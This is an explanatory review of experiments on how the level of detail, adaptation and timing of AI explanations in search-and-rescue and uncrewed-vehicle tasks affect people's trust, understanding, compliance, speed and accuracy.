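Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, a doctoral dissertation, tested how much of a model's output to show the planner of a wilderness search. Twenty-five students assigned four search teams to segments of a map, with up to five rounds to find a lost person. A computer model simulated where the person might have wandered, and each student saw its results in four forms, from the least detailed to the most:

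- four rings around the starting point, showing where the person would be with 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% probability
- search segments shaded by their total probability
- a heatmap of the whole area
- the simulated paths themselves, drawn as lines

The table gives the median results. Wang calls the first measure transparency, but it consists of people's ratings of how well they understood the model and the display.

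| | Rings | Shaded segments | Heatmap | Simulated paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 3.33 | 5.00 | 5.17 | 5.33 |
| Time per round (heatmap = 1) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

People felt they understood the simulated paths less well than the heatmap, although the paths contained more information. Trust was lowest with the rings and did not differ significantly among the other three displays. Wang suggests that people may take any reasonable disclosure as a sign of good intentions, so a little detail raises trust but more detail doesn't raise it further.

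Students also followed the model least when they saw rings. Their compliance score, which was 1 if they always chose the most probable remaining segments, was 0.27 with rings, 0.72 with the heatmap and 0.69 with the paths. The score depends on each segment's probability, which the rings did not show, so the low score does not mean that students rejected the model's advice.

People took about a third longer per round with the simulated paths than with the other displays. Wang reports that the simulated paths also led to the most accurate decisions, so choosing how much detail to show would mean trading speed for accuracy. But the number of rounds people needed did not differ significantly among the displays (p = 0.06), so the slowdown is better established than the gain in accuracy.

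The shaded segments were the least mentally demanding, significantly less demanding than the rings or the paths. They were not the simplest display, but they suited the decision because students had to choose segments and could see the total probability in each one. For someone in a hurry, how well a display fits the decision may matter more than how much detail it shows.

In a later experiment in the same dissertation, 38 people supervised a drone searching for a lost person. This time, they rated the most detailed of the fixed displays highest for understanding and trust. The results may differ because the most detailed display in the drone experiment used a heatmap with terrain markers, while the earlier one showed a tangle of simulated paths. Together, the experiments suggest that people can cope with a lot of detail if the display organizes it well.

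Detail can also distract people from the evidence. In an online experiment from 2023, eight people, most of them from Denmark's emergency services, handled alerts from five simulated drones. Each alert showed a photograph with a red box around an object, and people either ignored it or marked it for inspection. In half of the sessions, a panel also named the type of object, listed its colours and gave the AI's confidence. The easier sessions had 6 alerts a minute and the harder ones had 14.

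At the higher rate, people spent 3.2 seconds on each alert instead of 4.3. The panel did not change their speed. With the panel, they ignored roughly 44% of the alerts that deserved inspection, compared with 23% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The researchers suspected that people were comparing the words in the panel with the description of the missing person instead of looking at the photograph. However, each session used different photographs, so some sets may have been harder, and eight people are too few to be sure. All eight said they preferred having the panel.

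### Fitting the explanation to the person

*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether explanations work better when an agent adapts them to its human teammate. The 46 participants led simulated robots through a disaster site for about five minutes. The robots found obstacles and survivors, and either acted alone, gave advice or asked for it. In an earlier survey, people had ranked styles of explanation, such as giving the robot's confidence, for each situation. For half of the participants, the robots used the styles that seemed to suit a team leader best, and for the rest they picked a style at random. Both groups received about the same amount of information.

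| | Random style | Adapted style |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 |
| Times people followed the robot's advice | 6.17 | 4.70 |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% |

All these differences except the last were statistically significant. People with adapted explanations trusted the robots more but followed their advice about a quarter less often. (The thesis's medians for following advice point the other way, probably because someone swapped them.) Kap suggests that people understood the robots better and so made up their own minds more often. That would be good if they were rejecting bad advice, but the number of survivors is little evidence that they were.

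The adapted styles suited a role rather than an individual, so everyone in the adapted group got the same style in the same situation, while the random group saw the style change unpredictably. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from consistency, which would be much easier to provide than an explanation tailored to each person.

In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues ran an online search-and-rescue experiment with 60 people. The agent adapted its explanations to each person's workload, performance or trust, or varied them at random. Personalized explanations could raise trust and satisfaction but also lower performance. Another Delft experiment, with 42 people, matched the amount of information to people's gaming experience and found no evidence that this helped.

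An agent may also adjust its behaviour to how far it trusts the person, for example by leaving them fewer tasks if they have been unreliable. People could find such changes puzzling or insulting, so explaining them seems sensible. Guan (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, tested this with 40 people in a simulated rescue. Half worked with an agent that explained how much it trusted them and what it decided as a result. The other half worked with an agent that only described what it was doing.

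The explanations made no significant difference to people's trust in the agent, their satisfaction or the team's performance. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the agent more, which Guan takes as a sign that the quality of explanations matters for trust. But trust could instead raise satisfaction with the explanations, since people who like an agent may rate everything about it highly.

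### Adapting to trust and stress

In the experiment with 38 people, Wang also tested a display that changed its level of detail according to trust. After each find, people rated their trust in the drone's recommendations. If trust rose, the display stayed the same. If trust held steady, the system added detail until it reached the most detailed display, then began removing it. If trust fell, the system switched from adding detail to removing it, or from removing to adding. The idea was that people need more information while they are getting to know a system and less once they trust it.

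Trust grew about as fast with this display as with the most detailed one and levelled off at about the same point, even though people did not have to look at every detail all the time. Reducing what people have to look at is useful if the drone deserves their trust, but the method is designed to increase trust whether or not the drone's advice is good. If the drone were faulty, the method would keep adjusting the display in response to justified doubts. A safer method would compare people's trust with the drone's record and add detail when the two differed.

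Asking for a rating after every find would also be impractical in an emergency. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes that a system instead infer a person's stress, workload and trust from signals and adjust its explanations to match. During a rescue, for example, it might begin with short spoken alerts and explain more once the situation had calmed down.

Wang's system removes detail once a person trusts it, on the grounds that they no longer need it. The 2025 proposal instead gives more detailed explanations to people who trust the system and are calm, on the assumption that they can take them in. People who are calm but distrustful are a difficult case for the proposal because they may have the most use for a detailed explanation.

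Much of the proposal needs testing. A system would have to tell stress from physical effort in someone climbing over rubble, and distrust from distraction. It is also unknown whether shortening explanations for people under stress would improve their decisions. Time pressure already makes people check less, and an alert without reasons would give them less to check. A short alert that included the system's confidence might avoid this problem.

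### Letting people choose

A simpler way to fit an explanation to a person's needs is to let them decide how much to see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two studies in which people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions. They used a low-transparency display, a high-transparency display, and one that let them choose between the two levels.

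When they had the choice, people selected the higher level of explanation on 41% of missions, and did so more often when a mission seemed difficult. They did not choose it more often when the stakes were higher, although the cost-of-reading model predicts that they would. With the choice, people were no better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice than with either fixed display.

Letting people choose when to see more information can help only if they know when they need it. A mission may seem hard when the advice is right, or easy when it is wrong, and if it seems easy, people have no reason to look further. The choice also makes sense only if the extra information has a drawback. In these studies, people decided faster with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one, so hiding the extra information on easy missions saved no time.

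The fixed high-transparency display did not make people's decisions more accurate either, although it did in the experiment with 25- and 12-second deadlines. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined the results of their studies that used this task, and found that higher transparency improved accuracy overall, reduced decision time and workload, and raised trust. For this kind of display, it is probably best to leave the information on by default.

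A system could instead tell people when their trust seems wrong. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, some people were told to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust was inappropriate. This feedback did not improve their use of the advice or increase the benefit of a more transparent display. People were more accurate and decided faster with the more transparent display.

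The transparent display made checking easier, whereas the feedback only encouraged people to check more. A reminder to take one's time would probably be even less useful under time pressure.

### Spending time where the AI is unsure

When total time is limited, a system can help people spend it on the right cases. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed giving people more time for decisions on which the AI has low confidence. They wanted to reduce anchoring, in which a person starts from the AI's answer and does not move far enough away from it. Their experiments suggested that extra time weakens anchoring, and that allocating time by confidence, with an explanation, improved decisions when the AI was unsure and wrong.

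Suppose a person has 100 seconds for ten cases. The AI is 95% confident about seven of them and 60% confident about the other three, and these percentages match how often it is right. On average, it will make 0.35 errors in the seven confident cases and 1.2 in the three uncertain ones, which is more than three-quarters of the total. An equal split would give each case 10 seconds. If the person instead spends 4 seconds on each confident case, 24 seconds are left for each uncertain one, which may be long enough to read a proper explanation and check it.

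This works only if the AI's confidence is accurate. A model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of case would draw people's attention away from the errors they most need to catch. Even if its confidence is accurate, about one in every three sets of ten cases would have an error among the seven quick ones, and 4 seconds might not be enough to notice it. Where such an error could kill someone, the person checking may need a minimum time for every case, however confident the AI is.
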